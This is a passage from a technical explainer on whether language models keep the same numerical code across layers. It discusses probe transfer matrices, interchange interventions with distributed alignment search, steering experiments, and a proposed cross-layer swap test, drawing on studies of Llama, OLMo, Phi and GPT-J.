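The table also shows that a probe can score below chance. After a turn of 25 degrees, every reading is exactly one too high, so the probe gets no digits right, while guessing would get a tenth of them right. Zero accuracy with a constant error suggests that the clock has turned, whereas chance accuracy with scattered errors suggests that it has moved elsewhere or disappeared.

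Real hidden states are noisy, so accuracy declines gradually as the code turns. If the noise in the angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the probe reads almost every digit correctly at its own layer. Its accuracy falls to about 95% after a turn of 10 degrees, 73% after 15 degrees, and 8% after 25 degrees. A moderately low entry in the matrix can therefore mean that the code is nearly the same but has turned close to the limit.

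The tolerance of 1.8 degrees applies when a probe reads a slow clock on its own. The wave probes in the central study add up the evidence from all clocks, which makes them less sensitive to rotation. Suppose that the period-100 clock turns by 10 degrees and the period-10 clock does not move. The combined scores are about 1.98 for 7, 1.80 for 8 and 1.90 for 17, so the probe still reads 7. The fast clock fixes the last digit, so the slow clock only has to separate 7 from 17, which are 36 degrees apart on it. In this two-clock code, either clock can turn by about 18 degrees before the probe makes a mistake.

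The effect of a longer vector also depends on the probe. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them. For a wave probe, doubling the hidden state h doubles the score of every candidate number, so the highest-scoring candidate stays the same. But a magnitude probe fails badly. If it estimates log₂ 742 as a·h, with no constant term, then doubling h doubles the estimated logarithm, and the reading goes from 742 to 742², or about 550,000. A researcher using a magnitude probe could therefore mistake the usual growth in hidden-state length for a change of code.

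A constant offset can cause errors in both kinds of probe. If layer 12 adds 0.5 to the horizontal coordinate of every number, 7 moves from (−0.31, −0.95) to (0.19, −0.95). Its angle is now about 281 degrees, so the probe outputs 8. Subtracting each layer's average hidden state before probing removes this error.

Models rotate their codes between layers in at least some tasks. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies models that continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. In early layers, the tokens for A and B lie in separate subspaces according to their role. By the later layers, the model has rotated these subspaces if the rule is ABA, but not if it is ABB. A probe trained on early layers would then work on later layers for ABB prompts but fail for ABA prompts. A transfer test cannot distinguish a rotated code from an unrelated one, so researchers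 have to fit a rotation to tell them apart, as Juan and colleagues did between text and image inputs.

### Results for Llama, OLMo and Phi

In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found a broad block of middle layers, excluding the first and last, in which a probe trained on one layer can read the numbers at the others. The pattern was largely similar in the other models, with the weakest transfer in OLMo 2 1B. In the second design, in all six models, probes correctly read close to 100% of the held-out numbers at the intermediate layers left out of training.

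These accuracies limit how much the code can change between middle layers. If models used only the two clocks in the example, a turn of much more than 18 degrees would make a transferred probe misread almost every number. Real codes have more waves, and some could compensate for others, so 18 degrees is only a rough limit. But if the layers used unrelated directions, it would be hard to explain such high accuracy on unseen numbers.

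Štefánik and colleagues described the transfer more cautiously in their October 2025 preprint than in the final version, emphasising that probes work well at "close-by layers" and writing of minor shifts from layer to layer. For the second design, the preprint reported 95 to 100% on the intermediate layers of three models. In the abstract of the final version, they call number representations "broadly interchangeable" across a wide range of experiments. Transfer between nearby layers alone would be a much weaker result, since it would also fit a code that drifts a little at each layer and ends up far from where it began. Llama 3.2 1B did not change between the two versions of the paper, so if the block really is wider in the later one, the cause must be the probe or its training.

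The weak transfer in OLMo 2 1B is harder to interpret, because the model might have a less stable code than the others or its probes might have overfitted more. The comparison across models uses bare sums, and the overfitting that makes probes trained on bare sums fail on natural text could also make them fail at other layers. If a pooled probe worked as well on OLMo 2 1B's middle layers as on those of the other models, overfitting would be the better explanation.

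The way researchers tune a probe can add to the problem. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) examines how probes for properties such as truthfulness transfer between models. Some of these probes give extra weight to directions that vary little within a class. This helps in the model where they were trained, but the same directions may be noisy in another. Reducing this extra weight consistently improved transfer. On one dataset, TruthfulQA, removing it entirely lowered the score in the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised the score after transfer from 0.81 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

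The gain of 0.01 is small, and transfer between models is harder than transfer between layers, but the setting that makes a probe most accurate on its own layer may not make it most accurate on others. Štefánik and colleagues chose penalties that improved accuracy on unseen numbers. If they had chosen penalties for accuracy on unseen layers, some entries in the matrix might have been higher.

### Why the first and last layers are different

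The first and last layers still contain most of the information about a number, but in a different form, so probes trained on other layers fail there. In the revised study, the accuracy of probes tested on the same layer they were trained on fell below 80% only twice. The six models have twelve first and last layers in total, so in at least ten of them, a probe trained on that layer reads at least 80% of the unseen numbers correctly.

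Štefánik and colleagues explain this by how many features represent each number, where a feature is one of the sine waves in the probe. In their account, the input and output embeddings spread each number over many features, while the middle layers use a small set in a consistent order. They found that probes for the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B have very few weights above 10⁻⁵. They suggest that training rewards confident predictions, and that using more features makes the possible output tokens easier to separate. Training does not put this pressure directly on the middle layers, which may do better with fewer, more informative features.

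The caption of the figure showing these weights contradicts the text. The caption says the first and last layers represent numbers "in a systematically sparser fashion", meaning with fewer features. The text is more likely to be right, because it repeats its claim in several places and ties it to a specific observation about the weights. But the discrepancy affects the only direct evidence for the explanation.

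Another weakness of the measurement is that a fixed cut-off such as 10⁻⁵ is not equally strict at every layer. Where hidden states are short, a probe needs larger weights to produce the same scores, so more of its weights will exceed the cut-off. Embeddings are usually shorter than later hidden states, so some of the apparent spread at the first layer could reflect the length of the vectors. Dividing each layer's hidden states by their average length before training the probe would make the counts comparable.

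Even if the text is right, a difference in the number of features doesn't fully explain the failure. If an embedding contained the few waves used by the middle layers, in the same directions, plus many others, a probe trained on the middle layers would ignore the others and read the number correctly. It fails only if the waves it needs are missing, point in different directions, or are too weak compared with the rest of the vector. A probe trained on embeddings, however, may rely on many small contributions that the middle layers no longer have. The difference in feature count therefore predicts poor transfer from the first layer to the middle layers, but not necessarily in the other direction.

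Pooled probes help separate these cases. A probe trained on every layer except the first is trained on each number in many contexts, so it should learn to ignore whatever else varies. It still does much worse at the first layer than at the middle ones, so overfitting to the embeddings cannot be the whole explanation. In OLMo 2 7B and the largest Phi 4 model, the middle layers also spread numbers over many features. Pooled probes generalise better in these two models, as expected if the contrast between few and many features causes the failure, but their accuracy still drops sharply at the ends. The contrast therefore seems to account for only part of the failure.

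The explanation based on output training also fits some models better than others. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so training the output layer directly changes the input embeddings. In models with separate matrices, the first layer needs another explanation.

The difference at the last layer may have a more mundane cause. Before the output layer, a Llama model normalises the hidden state and then multiplies each coordinate by a different learned factor. The widely used Transformers library returns the last hidden state with this step applied and the earlier ones without it. Unequal factors stretch some coordinates more than others, which can distort a clock and change its angles. If the researchers used the library's output unchanged, part of the difference comes from the normalisation rather than the last layer itself. Repeating the test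 on the hidden state from just before this step would show whether it does.

### How demanding is the second test?

Leaving out one layer keeps both of its neighbours in the training data. A probe tested on layer 9 has trained on layers 8 and 10, whose hidden states may be almost the same as layer 9's.

Several studies have measured this similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a very high cosine between neighbouring layers, often close to 1, in all the Llama and Qwen models examined. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.95 in a run of later layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) shows that in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, the similarity falls as the gap between layers widens, and the last layer has little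 similarity to the early ones.

High cosines don't prove that the number code is equally stable. Hidden states tend to share a few dominant directions regardless of the token, which raises the cosine between any two of them. The number code may also take up only a small part of the vector. If it accounts for 5% of the squared length, it could change completely without lowering the cosine below 0.95.

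The transfer matrix is more direct evidence that the test is easy. For Llama 3.2 1B, it shows that a probe trained on one layer already reads nearby layers well. If a probe trained only on layer 8 can read layer 9, a probe trained on layers 8 and 10 and thirteen or fourteen others almost certainly can too, so its success adds little. The probe has to extrapolate only at the first and last layers, which have a neighbour on just one side, and these are the layers where it fails. The reason is probably the difference between embeddings and middle layers, but the design also makes the test hardest there.

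A pooled probe can also succeed when the code slowly drifts. Suppose the period-10 clock turns by 2 degrees from each layer to the next across the 15 middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, numbered 2 to 16. The clock would turn by 28 degrees in total, and a probe trained at layer 2 would misread every digit from layer 12 onwards. A probe trained on the pool would settle near the average position, at layer 9, and no middle layer is more than 14 degrees from that. Leaving out any one layer moves the average by at most 1 degree. The probe in the second design would therefore succeed at all 15 layers, even though probes trained at layers 2 and 16 would give different readings for every digit.

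A pooled probe can succeed even when the model has two unrelated codes. Suppose the early layers keep the clock in one plane, the late layers keep it in another, and each plane is empty where the model isn't using it. The probe has hundreds of directions, so it can learn both planes. Only the first plane would contribute to the score at an early layer, and only the second at a late layer. The same probe would then read every layer, even though the early and late layers had no coordinates in common. If researchers leave layer 5 out of training, the probe can still learn the early plane from layers 4 and 6.

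Leaving a whole block of layers out of training would remove the near-copies. A researcher could train on layers 2 to 6 and 12 to 16 and test on layers 7 to 11, which puts layer 9 three steps from the nearest training layer. The accuracy at each distance would show how quickly transfer declines. This would still not be enough to detect drift or two codes, because in the drift example the average position of the training layers is still layer 9, and with two codes the probe still learns both planes.

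Training on the early half of the layers and testing on the late half would be a stricter test. A probe trained on layers 2 to 9 sees no late layer, so it can't learn a separate late code. If the clock moves to a new plane halfway through, accuracy falls to chance at layers 10 to 16. In the drift example, the probe fits the code's angle midway between layers 5 and 6, so it is 19 degrees off at layer 15 and 21 degrees off at layer 16, and it misreads both. Smaller drifts would pass this test too, but they would matter little to anyone using the probe. Researchers should also train on the late half and test on the early half, because transfer can work better in one direction than the other.

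For now, the distant entries in the transfer matrix come closest to this test. A probe trained at a single early layer can't have learned a second code for the late layers, so a second code can't explain its success there. The broad block in Llama 3.2 1B is therefore better evidence for shared coordinates than the near-perfect accuracies of the second design. The half-split would combine the advantages of both designs, since pooling the early layers also makes the probe less likely to depend on any one of them.

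### Other patterns in a transfer matrix

A stable code produces a square block of high accuracies, as in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A drifting code produces a band along the diagonal, because each probe works only on layers near its own. An abrupt change in the code produces two blocks with low accuracies between them. Two studies from 2026 contain matrices with a division between early and late layers, and the cause appears to differ between them.

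In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict these scores. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the scores at layer 2, rising to about 0.83 around layers 29 to 32. Probes trained at about layer 26 or later also predicted well at the other layers in that range, but probes did poorly when trained on early layers and tested on late ones, or the reverse.

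Preferences can therefore be decoded at every layer tested, but no single set of coordinates works for all of them. Longer vectors or a constant offset probably don't explain the failure, because Gilg and colleagues measured transfer by correlation, which stays the same when all predictions grow by the same factor or shift by the same amount. They also compared the directions of the probes' weights and found the same division, with early directions nearly perpendicular to late ones.

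Comparing weights this way gives weaker evidence than testing transfer. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues trained separate probes for seven personas, characters the model plays, such as a mathematician or a villain. The average cosine similarity between different probes' weights was only 0.09, yet each probe predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity between the personas' preferences would suggest. Two probes can have very different weights and still give similar predictions, because several directions of the hidden state may vary together.

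The early and late layers might hold the same preference in different directions, or the early probes might be reading something else. The topic of a task is a good candidate, because topic alone partly predicts the preferences of a model that dislikes harmful requests and enjoys storytelling. At layer 32, Gilg and colleagues removed the direction that their probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was almost as accurate on tasks like those in training but generalised far less well to new topics, which shows how easily a probe can use such a substitute. This explanation is less plausible for numbers, because a probe that correctly reads 742 without having trained on it can hardly be relying on something that merely tends to accompany 742.

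The division between layers is sharper in the Sudoku example. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. A Sudoku grid has 27 groups of cells (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), each of which must contain every digit once. For each group and digit, a linear probe predicted whether the digit was already in the group, for a total of 243 probes per layer. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect at one another's layers.

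Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent in the early layers, appears at layer 4 and stays the same through layer 7. The diagonal of the matrix supports the claim that it is absent early on. The probes trained at the earliest layers do not read the groups reliably even at those layers, so their failure at other layers cannot show whether the coordinates change. In the persona study, early probes did work at their own layers. The two matrices look alike away from the diagonal, but the early layers in the persona study hold readable information in a different form from the later ones, while those in Kniazev and Fijalkow's study have not yet produced it in a form that a linear probe can read.

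The break at layer 4 may also look more abrupt than it is. Kniazev and Fijalkow count a reading as correct only if the probes are right about a digit in all 27 groups. If the probes' errors were independent, all 27 would be right 6% of the time if each probe were 90% accurate, and 76% of the time if each were 99% accurate. A modest improvement in the individual probes can therefore look like a sudden change. Scoring numbers by exact match has a similar effect, because reading 742 as 741 scores no better than reading it as 12.

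Another test in the same study shows that a probe can fail to transfer solely because of its threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes at the point where the puzzle's clues end and applied them at later steps of the solution. The probes' accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up. Each probe classifies a digit as present when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, which the researchers had fitted on mostly empty grids. They then measured whether the probes still scored present digits higher than absent ones, which does not depend on the threshold. For the middle layers, this measure stayed at about 1.0, its maximum, throughout the solution.

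Researchers can make a similar check when a number probe fails at a distant layer. The wave probe scores each of the thousand candidates, so they can record the correct number's rank and how far the top-scoring candidate is from it. If 742 usually ranks second to 743, and 315 to 316, the clocks have probably rotated slightly. If the correct numbers rank no higher than the others, the probe's directions no longer encode the number.

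## Checking whether later layers use the code

A probe trained at layer 5 can read a number at layer 12 even if no part of the model uses it there. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a number written early may remain there while later layers compute other things. Štefánik and colleagues expect the residual stream to explain part of the consistency they found. To show that later layers use the code, researchers have to change the number inside the model and see whether the output changes to match.

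### What each part of a layer adds

To find what keeps the code consistent across layers, Štefánik and colleagues probed the vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks produce inside each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Some parts of the attention block encode the number accurately, but the block's final output, which is added to the residual stream, has largely lost the sinusoidal pattern. The feed-forward block's output has regained much of it. They conclude that the residual stream does the most to keep the code stable from layer to layer.

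Attention only adds to the stream, so the feed-forward block that follows can still take the number from there. They describe this block as reconstructing the pattern, but that doesn't mean it repairs a number that attention has damaged.

This result is weak evidence that layers read the number. A feed-forward block's only input is the stream at its own token, so if its output contains 742, it must have responded to 742 in the stream. But almost any transformation of a vector that contains a number will preserve some trace of that number, so the block might be calculating something unrelated and passing the number along as a by-product. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show how large the block's addition is compared with what the stream already holds.

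### More than a copy of the embedding

The simplest persistence explanation is that the token's embedding remains unchanged in the middle layers and the probe decodes the number from it. If layers 1 to 10 added nothing that depends on the number, the embedding would be the only part of the hidden state after layer 10 that differs between 742 and 743, so a probe trained there would have to rely on it. The same probe should also work on the embedding itself, at least after the researchers subtract each layer's average hidden state.

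In the transfer matrix, probes trained on middle layers fail at the first layer, especially in the Llama models. Unless a shift in the average explains the failure, some early layer must change how the number is encoded. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar break in the 28-layer GPT-J. They replaced the hidden state of a number in a sum with a fitted helix, their combination of clocks and a straight line. The replacement worked much better after the first layer than on the embeddings.

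But the new code, like the old one, could persist without any later layer reading it. Suppose that layer 1 rewrites every number as a set of clocks and that layers 2 to 15 never read or change them. Probes would transfer well among the middle layers but fail to transfer between those layers and the embedding. Štefánik and colleagues observed this pattern, so we can't tell from the transfer matrix whether any later layer reads the clocks.

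### Swapping one number for another

An interchange intervention directly tests whether later layers use the code. Researchers run the model on two prompts, a base and a source. They replace part of a hidden state in the base run with the corresponding part from the source run, let the remaining layers run, and check the answer. For example, the base might be 5 + 2 and the source 7 + 1. If the replaced part holds the first operand and later layers use it, the model should answer 7 + 2 = 9. The original answers are 7 and 8, so the model can't get 9 by repeating either one. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

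The difficulty is knowing which part to replace. A number is rarely stored in a few coordinates that hold nothing else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

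h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Our base input is (0, 1) and our source input is (1, 1). Replacing only the base's first input with the source's should make the network output "true", because both inputs would then be 1. Replacing h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. But if we first turn the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ and turning the result forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true". A researcher who swapped only individual units would therefore have missed that the network keeps its two inputs separate.

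Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find suitable directions automatically. In a language model, the replacement takes this form:

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states of the base and the source. The k columns of the matrix R are directions in the hidden state, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rᵀh_b and Rᵀh_s are the positions of the two states along these directions. The formula replaces the base's position with the source's and leaves the rest of the base's hidden state unchanged. To find R, researchers freeze the model's weights and adjust the directions by gradient descent until the swaps produce the predicted answers. They then test the directions on new pairs of prompts.

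On a single clock of period 10, the digit 5 is at (−1, 0) and the digit 7 is at about (−0.31, −0.95). Suppose a third coordinate records something about the sentence, with the value 0.4 in the base and 0.9 in the source. If R picks out the two clock coordinates, the swap turns (−1, 0, 0.4) into (−0.31, −0.95, 0.4), which changes the number from 5 to 7 without changing the information about the sentence.

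DAS has an advantage over probing because it selects directions by their effect on the answer, and swapping a copy that the model doesn't use has no effect. But a successful swap can still be misleading in at least two ways.

First, the directions may hold something other than the quantity the researchers intended. Geiger and colleagues found this in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A set of directions seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", but actually held the two words themselves. Similarly, a swap that appears to replace a sum might be replacing both of its operands. Second, the patched state combines parts of two runs, and the model may never produce such a state by itself. Later layers might react to it in ways that reveal little about normal processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal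 interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem.

### Steering towards the right answer

Štefánik and colleagues changed hidden states too, but they constructed the new content from a probe instead of taking it from another prompt. They worked on multiplication and division problems that a model had got wrong. At each of the upper layers, they trained a wave probe to read the correct result. They then created a thousand artificial vectors, one for each possible result. Each vector e_y started out random, and they adjusted it until the probe read it as the number y. Finally, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into the hidden state:

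h′ = αh + (1 − α)e_y

The hidden state stays the same when α is 1, and the artificial vector replaces it completely when α is 0. In the best cases, the intervention corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

This is evidence that the directions a probe reads can affect the output. Only the probe connected the artificial vector to the right answer, so the vector would have acted like noise if the rest of the model used nothing the probe reads. The new probe, which learns its own waves, also produced better vectors than the older wave probe in all but four combinations of model, layer and operation.

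However, the experiment doesn't give the model a way to correct its own arithmetic, because the researchers had to know that 7 × 8 is 56 to choose the vector for 56. The percentages are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best α for each layer, operation and probe. A useful comparison would be to steer towards a wrong number with the same strength. If the model then gave that wrong number equally often, we could be more confident that it was reading a value from the vector.

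The steering experiment also doesn't test whether layers share a code. Each layer had its own probe and therefore its own artificial vectors, so the vector for 56 at one layer could point in a completely different direction from the vector for 56 at the next. The experiment also concerned results, while the transfer matrix concerns numbers already in the text. Because the steering took place in the upper layers, the vectors may have acted on the output layer directly, without any layer in between calculating with them. To test for a shared code, researchers could use one layer's vectors unchanged at another layer.

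### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues give a much fuller account of how a model uses a number. They studied four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers: months ("what month is six months after August?"), weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary addition with numbers up to 100. In the months task, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts it into February instead of moving round its circle of months.

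They first swapped whole hidden states to find where the calculation takes place. The offset, such as "six", reaches the last token of the prompt at layer 15. The month or day arrives there from its own token a few layers later, and the answer appears around layer 18. They then applied DAS at the last token, before and after the feed-forward block of layer 18. They trained it on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and tested it on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. The table gives the share of test swaps that produced the predicted answer.

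| Task | Starting value, before the block | Offset, before the block | Result, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just before the block, the starting month and the offset can be swapped separately. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes the model answer December, two months after October. Just after the block, the accuracy of swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, and the result can be swapped instead. The directions for the result therefore probably don't just hold both operands side by side, because the operands should then still have been easy to swap separately.

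Ordinary sums are an exception before the block, with accuracies of only 62% to 64% for the two operands. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands are more fused in this task. This seems plausible, because both are plain numbers and their order doesn't affect the answer, so the model can add them without keeping them apart. In the months task, by contrast, one operand is a month and the other is a number.

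#### The same sum in different tasks

A successful swap of the result might only transfer the word the model is about to write. Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping between tasks. They took the state from "six months after August" and inserted it into an ordinary sum, using the result directions of both tasks. If the state had already contained February, the model should have become more likely to answer with a month, but this never happened. In more than 60% of cases, it gave the sum (here 8 + 6 = 14) or the sum plus 100. The extra 100 may appear because sums of months never reach the hundreds, so the state has no information about that digit.

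The swaps also gave different results for prompts that have the same month as their answer. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers when the researchers moved the two states into an addition prompt. When the model had answered a months question incorrectly, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). In those cases, the state already contained the right sum, so the mistake must have come later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

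Swaps in the other direction worked too. Inserting the state from 6 + 8 into a months prompt should produce February. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months the accuracy was about the same as without intervention. To predict the results for weekdays, though, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that the model counts Monday as 5, and they acknowledge that they don't understand its numbering of weekdays.

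#### Twenty-eight neurons

They then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, so they measured how much of that vector lies in the directions that DAS had found for the result. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, exceeded the threshold for ordinary sums. Of these 28, the months task uses 16, the weekdays task uses 15, and the hours task uses 25. The hours task also uses one neuron outside the group.

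Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. On months questions with offsets up to twelve, accuracy fell from 81% to 37%. When the researchers instead kept these 28 and set every other neuron in the block to zero, the model still got 86% of the sums right. Most of the additional errors involved two large operands, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons for slow waves.

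The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the clock with the same period, and the neurons' contributions add up to a vector that points at the sum. In the group with period 2, one neuron responds when the sum is odd and the other when it is even. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, for instance from 14 towards 13 and 15. So the fast clocks help separate the answer from nearby numbers, as their geometry suggests.

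#### How hard the clocks have to be pushed

Feucht and colleagues also steered the clocks directly. They took each clock's directions at layer 18 from their sine and cosine probes. For "four months after March", for example, where the sum is 7, they set the clocks to 6 and expected the model to answer June instead of July. Averaged over all prompts, the steering worked for all four tasks, even though they had trained the probes only on ordinary sums, with no months, weekdays or hours.

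But steering worked only when Feucht and colleagues made the clocks ten times larger than normal, and even then the results varied between prompts. It mostly succeeded for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". They infer that the clocks at layer 18 may not fully override later calculations.

The swaps with DAS needed no such amplification. The stream may contain further information about the sum, which the swaps replaced and the steering left in place. Another possibility is that the directions from which a probe best reads a clock differ slightly from those along which the model writes it, which could make steering along the probe's directions less effective. Juan and colleagues found that the clocks account for most of the usable code in this model. They ranked the 16 directions of a DAS subspace by how closely they matched the waves, and the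 top 11 recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, 11 such directions recovered only about 23%.

### Reuse across tasks and across depth

Feucht and colleagues show that one mechanism at one depth serves four tasks. Their swaps do not test whether the same code is used at several depths, because every swap between tasks took the state from one layer and inserted it at the same layer of the other run. They also trained the DAS directions separately for each layer. The sum could therefore have one set of coordinates at layer 18 and another at layer 20, and all their results would look the same.

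At the last token, the evidence suggests that the code changes with depth. Around layer 18, the model represents a number, such as 14. The circle of months becomes reliably readable there only between layers 22 and 25, once the model has converted the number into a month. In the hours task, a swap from the middle layers into an ordinary addition problem produces the full sum, such as 27, while a late swap produces the hour, 3. If a probe for the sum failed at layer 25, the reason might therefore be that the model had replaced the sum with a different quantity, rather than that the code had rotated.

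The code looks stable at the token for the month or weekday because the circle stays readable there throughout the layers, but later layers don't use it there for the answer. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the whole hidden state at that token, the swap stopped affecting the answer after about layers 15 to 17. By then, attention has copied the weekday to the last token, and later layers use the copy.

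Llama 3.1 8B's code for weekdays thus persists in layers where the model no longer uses it. Štefánik and colleagues tested their probes at the token of the number itself. If their models treat numbers the same way, the code that the probes find in the upper layers may be left over from earlier layers. In the transfer matrix, transfer from layer 5 to layer 12 would then involve two layers where the model uses the code, while transfer from layer 12 to layer 25 would partly show that nothing has overwritten it.

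This comparison has limits. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate circular probe for each layer, which shows that the circle remains readable but not that it keeps the same coordinates. A number no longer needed for one answer may also be needed for another. In a longer text, a later token might use attention to retrieve the same number from an upper layer. The swaps show only that the model doesn't do this when it answers this kind of question.

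### Which layers build and read a sum in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced ordinary addition through all the layers of GPT-J, which correctly answers 80.5% of sums with operands below 100. To test whether the helix contains what the model uses, they ran the model on a sum such as 37 + 25 and on a second sum with a different first operand. They then replaced the hidden state of that operand in the second run with the helix for 37, and measured how much this raised the score of 62, the answer to the first sum.

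At the best layer, the real hidden state increased the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. The nine directions in which the hidden states vary most increased it by 6.13, so the helix captures more than the largest variations. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state also harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. To check for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and this helix had no such effect.

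The helix fits some tasks less well. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the real state increased the score by 7.86, the nine largest directions by 6.65 and the helix by 5.16. The nine largest directions also did better than the helix on integer division by 5 and a simple equation. The hidden state therefore seems to contain information about numbers that a helix doesn't capture and that the model uses for some operations.

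In GPT-J, addition then proceeds in three stages at the last token:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two operands to the last token.
2. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, with help from a few attention heads.
3. Feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and increase the score of the matching number.

To assign these roles, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the inputs of the most influential neurons. In layers 14 to 18, the inputs rise and fall mainly with the two operands. From layer 19 on, they follow the sum, and more of the blocks' output directly affects the answer's score. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. They couldn't isolate the step that turns the operands' helices into the helix of the sum, but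 they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities for sums of angles.

The third stage comes closest to showing that several layers use one code. Eleven feed-forward blocks account for 95% of the effect of all 28, and seven of these eleven are in layers 19 to 27. All seven respond to the helix of the sum, so the code is both present and read in these layers. But the seven blocks may read it in different coordinates. The waves fitted to each neuron show which periods and phases it responds to, but not which directions in the residual stream carry those waves. If the helix rotated between layers 19 and 27, each block could have learned input weights that match the helix's orientation at its layer.

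Researchers could look for such a turn in the weights by calculating how strongly the neurons at layer 26 respond to the helix directions fitted at layer 19, compared with those fitted at layer 26. Any result would apply mainly to GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the sum affects the answer less than in GPT-J, which Kantamneni and Tegmark tentatively attribute to Llama's different type of feed-forward block.

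### The missing experiment

None of these studies moved a number's code from one layer to another. Their cross-layer probes didn't test whether the model uses the code, and their swaps, which did test this, stayed within a layer. Štefánik and colleagues also removed whole layers, which sends a layer's output to a later layer than usual, but this changes everything in the hidden state at once, whereas a cross-layer swap would move only the number.

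Suppose that we want to know whether layer j can use a number in the form it has at layer i. We first use DAS at layer i to find the directions R that hold the number there. We then measure how the source and the base differ along these directions at layer i, and add this difference to the base's hidden state at layer j:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ(base) + c · R(Rᵀhᵢ(source) − Rᵀhᵢ(base))

Adding a difference cancels any constant offset between the layers. The factor c allows for the code being larger at one layer than at the other, and leaving it out could make a shared code look like a different one. Suppose both layers have the same clock of period 10, but its radius is 1 at layer i and 2 at layer j. The base number is 5, which lies at (−2, 0) at layer j, and the source number is 7. Subtracting the base from the source at layer i gives about (0.69, −0.95). Adding this to the base at layer j without rescaling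 gives (−1.31, −0.95), which is at 216 degrees, the position of 6. With c = 2, the result is at the position of 7, as intended. Researchers should estimate c on one set of numbers and run the test on another.

The result is meaningful only in comparison with three other interventions at layer j:

- **A same-layer swap** uses directions and values from layer j itself. It shows how well any swap can work there.
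- **A random swap** uses the same number of random directions, chosen from those in which the hidden states at layer j actually vary. It shows how often the predicted answer appears by luck or general disruption.
- **A rotated swap** takes the difference from layer i and turns it into the coordinates of layer j, with a rotation fitted on other numbers.

We can then express the effect of the cross-layer swap as a share of what is possible:

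recovery = (cross-layer − random) / (same-layer − random)

If the cross-layer swap gives the predicted answer 70% of the time, the same-layer swap 90% and the random swap 10%, recovery is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%. High recovery would mean that the layers after j can use the number in layer i's coordinates. If recovery were low but the rotated swap worked well, the two layers would share the number's geometry but not its coordinates. If both the cross-layer and rotated swaps failed while the same-layer swap worked, the two layers' codes would differ by more than a rotation.

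The choice of token and layers is just as important. At an operand's token, both layers should come before attention has copied the number elsewhere, which in Llama 3.1 8B probably means before about layer 15. Beyond layer 17, even the same-layer swap would do almost nothing, so recovery would be a ratio of two tiny effects. At the last token, both layers should come after the model has formed the sum and before it converts the sum into something else. As with probes, neighbouring layers would make the test too easy, so the most informative pairs are as far apart as these limits allow.

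Feucht and colleagues have already trained DAS directions for the sum at the last token in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could start by taking a sum at layer 18 and inserting it at layers 19, 20 and 21.

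## When transfer fails: a rotated code or a different one

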